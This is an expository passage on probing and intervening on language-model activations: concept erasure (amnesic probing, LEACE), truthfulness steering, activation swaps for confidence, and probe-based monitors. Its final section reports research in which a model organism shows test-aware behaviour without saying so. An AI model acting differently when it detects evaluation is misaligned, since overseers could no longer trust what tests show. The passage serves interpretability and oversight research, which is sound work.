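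Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the loss from removal (the rank correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value, *p* = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it uses only six properties and compares them by raw accuracy. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy mainly because 86% of words share one label. Ranking the properties by the probe's gain over the most common label gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss. Ranking them by the number of directions removed gives exactly the same order as ranking them by loss, so the size of a loss can't show which property matters more, and Elazar and colleagues don't use it that way. The result for phrase boundaries still shows that a probe can do well on information that the output layer doesn't need.

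Removing a property can also remove features correlated with it. To test for this, the researchers gave the deleted labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical links, where it reached only 73.8%, so removing the links had deleted other information too.

The errors a model makes after a removal can be informative. When researchers removed information about 12 part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations, its accuracy at guessing hidden words fell from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners such as "a", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. For example, it guessed "rotate" instead of "and", "say" instead of "of", and "final" instead of "a".

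### Erasing a property exactly

Removing hundreds of directions is usually unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can't achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. This holds for any convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. With two classes, it is therefore enough to remove the difference between the class means, *δ*. The method, least-squares concept erasure, does so with the smallest average squared change:

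*h*′ = *h* − (*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*) ÷ *δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*δ*) *δ*

Here *μ* is the average of all activations and *Σ* is their covariance, without first subtracting the class means.

In the example, *μ* is (3, 2) and *δ* is (2, 0), so the formula simplifies to moving each point by −(1, −1)·(*h* − *μ*) along the first component. The positive examples each move one unit left, and the negative ones move one unit right. Each class then has one point at (2, 1) and one at (4, 3), so no classifier of any kind can separate them, and the unrelated variation along (1, 1) remains. The formula measures along (1, −1), the best direction for prediction, but moves points along (1, 0), the direction in which the classes differ on average.

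*LEACE* also reports a repeat of amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. Repeated projections removed 360 dimensions and still left some part-of-speech information decodable, while exact erasure removed only 17 dimensions. Repeated projections hurt word prediction most at layer 6. Exact erasure had a mild effect up to layer 8 and its strongest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had found that part of speech mattered most at layer 11 for visible words, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. The peak at layer 6 was therefore probably damage from removing so many dimensions.

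Because exact erasure does less damage, researchers can apply it at every layer in turn, so that later layers can't restore the property in linear form. The next table shows how erasing part of speech this way affects text prediction, measured in bits per byte (lower is better). Spectral attribute removal (SAL) is an older method that also equalises the class means but ignores correlations between components.

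| Change to the model | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Exact erasure | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Prediction from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions has almost no effect, so these models depend on directions associated with part of speech. The size of the effect is less certain, because two methods that both remove all linear information about part of speech give very different losses. After exact erasure, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a table of token frequencies would. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't do that, so the erasure must have disrupted something else too.

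*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages also don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a probe scores three positive cases −1, −1 and 2 and scores every negative case 0. Both classes average 0, but a positive case outranks a negative one in only a third of the pairs, so reversing the scores gives an AUROC of 0.67. The paper also describes an erasure method, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the activations and the labels of the model's main task. This addresses the problem of correlated features, but a researcher has to know in advance which one to protect.

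Nonlinear traces of a property can survive any of these methods, and a later layer may make them linear again. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. So if removing a property at one layer has little effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

### Moving an activation towards the right answer

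Instead of deleting what a probe reads, a researcher can change it and see whether the output changes to match. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did this with an LSTM language model that sometimes gave verbs the wrong number. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", it slightly preferred "suggest". The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural, paused the model just after the subject, and moved its activations a small step along the gradient that reduces the probe's error. For a logistic probe with weights *w*, that step is

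*h*′ = *h* + *η*(*y* − *p*)*w*

Here *y* is 1 if the correct verb is plural and 0 if it is singular, *p* is the probe's predicted probability of a plural, and *η* is the step size, which was 0.5. The activation moves further when the probe is more wrong.

After the step, the model preferred "suggests" by a clear margin. The share of ordinary sentences where it preferred the right verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and the share of nonsense sentences with the same grammar rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. The first gain amounts to only three of 41 sentences, so the second, 18 of 369, is more reliable. The change also persisted in parts of the network that the researchers had not modified.

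These gains show that the later calculation responds to the direction the probe found. They don't show that the model already had the right answer, because the step uses the correct label. Giulianelli and colleagues found that the change barely affected the prediction of other words, but don't report a comparison with random steps of the same size. The interventions on Othello-GPT are stronger evidence of the same kind, since they changed a whole set of legal moves in the predicted way.

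### A good direction for prediction can be poor for control

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make the language model LLaMA-7B more truthful without supplying the answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and fitted a linear probe to the output of every attention head to tell true answers from false ones. The best head's probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then picked the heads with the most accurate probes and, for every new token, added

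*ασθ*

to each head's output. Here *θ* is a direction, *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and *α* sets the strength of the shift.

They compared several choices of *θ*, each at the strength that worked best for it. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model that always replies "I have no comment" gets zero.

| Direction | Truthful answers, % | Truthful × informative, % |
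|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Random | 32.3 | 31.2 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 34.7 | 33.4 |
| Probe's weights | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| Difference between class means | 45.1 | 42.3 |

The probes were useful for choosing the heads, but their weights were not much better than a random direction for changing the answers. Li and colleagues therefore used the difference between the means in their other experiments. One of these raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

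The four-point example suggests why. Adding the mean difference turns the negative examples into the positive ones, while adding the separating direction, (1, −1), gives (2, 0) and (4, 2). The probe scores both as positive, but they don't match any activation the network has produced, so the later layers may not treat them as positive. Shifting along a probe's weights thus includes a change that the property never causes. Marks and Tegmark used the mean difference in their interventions on truth for this reason.

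As Li and colleagues increased the strength of the shift, the score rose and then fell. One variant shifted the individual components with the largest probe weights instead of whole heads. It made 55.3% of answers truthful, but it raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 2.16 to 4.01, while the main method raised it to 2.41. Activations that far outside their normal range can change an answer by disrupting the model generally, and we learn little about the property from such a change.

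Even with moderate shifts, a higher share of truthful answers may partly reflect caution. For Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, the share rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Caution can't explain all of the improvement, because shifts along directions fitted to TruthfulQA also raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on three multiple-choice question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

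### Swapping activations between questions

A researcher can avoid artificial directions by copying a real activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another. The two inputs should differ in the property and in as little else as possible. Otherwise, some other difference between them may be what changes the output.

Kumaran and colleagues used such swaps to find out how Gemma 3 27B produces confidence ratings for its trivia answers. The model might compute its confidence only when it reaches the request for a rating, or it might assess the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result at the line break that follows, and retrieve it later. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations at that line break cannot reflect the later request for a rating.

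The researchers took the activation at the line break after one answer and used it to replace the activation at the line break after the answer to another question. Activations from low-confidence answers lowered the stated confidence of high-confidence answers, and the reverse swap raised the stated confidence of low-confidence answers. The effect was greatest at layer 26. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence, which controlled for the change of question and answer, had much less effect. The activation at the line break therefore contains information about confidence that transfers between questions, which supports the second account.

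Probes alone would not have singled out the line break, because they could also read confidence and correctness at the next token, where none of the interventions had any effect. A probe at the colon just before the answer predicted confidence with an *R*² of about 0.2, and changing the activation there didn't alter the rating either.

But a lack of effect at one token doesn't prove that the model ignores the information there. The original prompt had more than a hundred tokens between the answer and the rating, and the same information may reach the rating by several routes. Preventing the last token from attending to the line break had no effect with that prompt, but with a much shorter one it changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control token. Kumaran and colleagues also checked that their changes were no larger than the normal differences between trials,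 and were about the same size at the line break and at the token after it, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the difference between the two tokens.

### Probing for the effect of a swap

In their study of chains of thought, Mehrafarin and Konstas labelled activations by the outcome of an intervention: whether copying one into an answer-only prompt made the model answer correctly. Their probe therefore predicts a causal effect. They also used these labels to build a direction for each question,

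*d* = *c*₊ − 0.5*c*₋

where *c*₊ is the average of the activations that gave the right answer when copied and *c*₋ is the average of those that didn't. They then rotated the last activation of the answer-only prompt to point along *d* without changing its length, which avoids one way of leaving the normal range. Like Li and colleagues, they used class averages instead of the probe's weights.

Average accuracy over the 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they reached 69% and 77% and used about ten times as many tokens.

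The labels depend on the correct answer, so the direction for each question comes from activations already known to produce that answer. These figures therefore don't show that 85% of the answers were already encoded in the models. Rotating towards *c*₊ alone gave 80% and 82%. When the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than without any rotation. So there is no sign yet of a general "solve this task" direction that one could use without knowing the answer. The experiment does show that changing a single activation can produce the right answer, and that the probe can identify which activations are likely to do so.

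### Monitoring and explaining

A monitor doesn't have to read information that the model uses. If a probe at the token after the line break reliably predicts low confidence, a developer can use it to send doubtful answers to a person, even if changing the activation there has no effect. The correlation only has to hold on the inputs the monitor will receive. Causal evidence may still help developers judge how long the correlation will last. Further training could remove information the model doesn't use without affecting its behaviour. Training can also change how the model encodes information it does use, so developers should test the probe again after each update.

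A claim about why a model behaved in a certain way needs a causal test. For example, a probe may show that a model's activations distinguish tests from real use, but not that this distinction affects what the model does. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in a model organism, adding a context probe's direction made test-like behaviour more common without a proportional increase in remarks about tests. This shows that the direction can influence behaviour. To show that it normally does, researchers would also have to remove the direction during ordinary tests, or swap in activations from real use, and find that the behaviour becomes less common.
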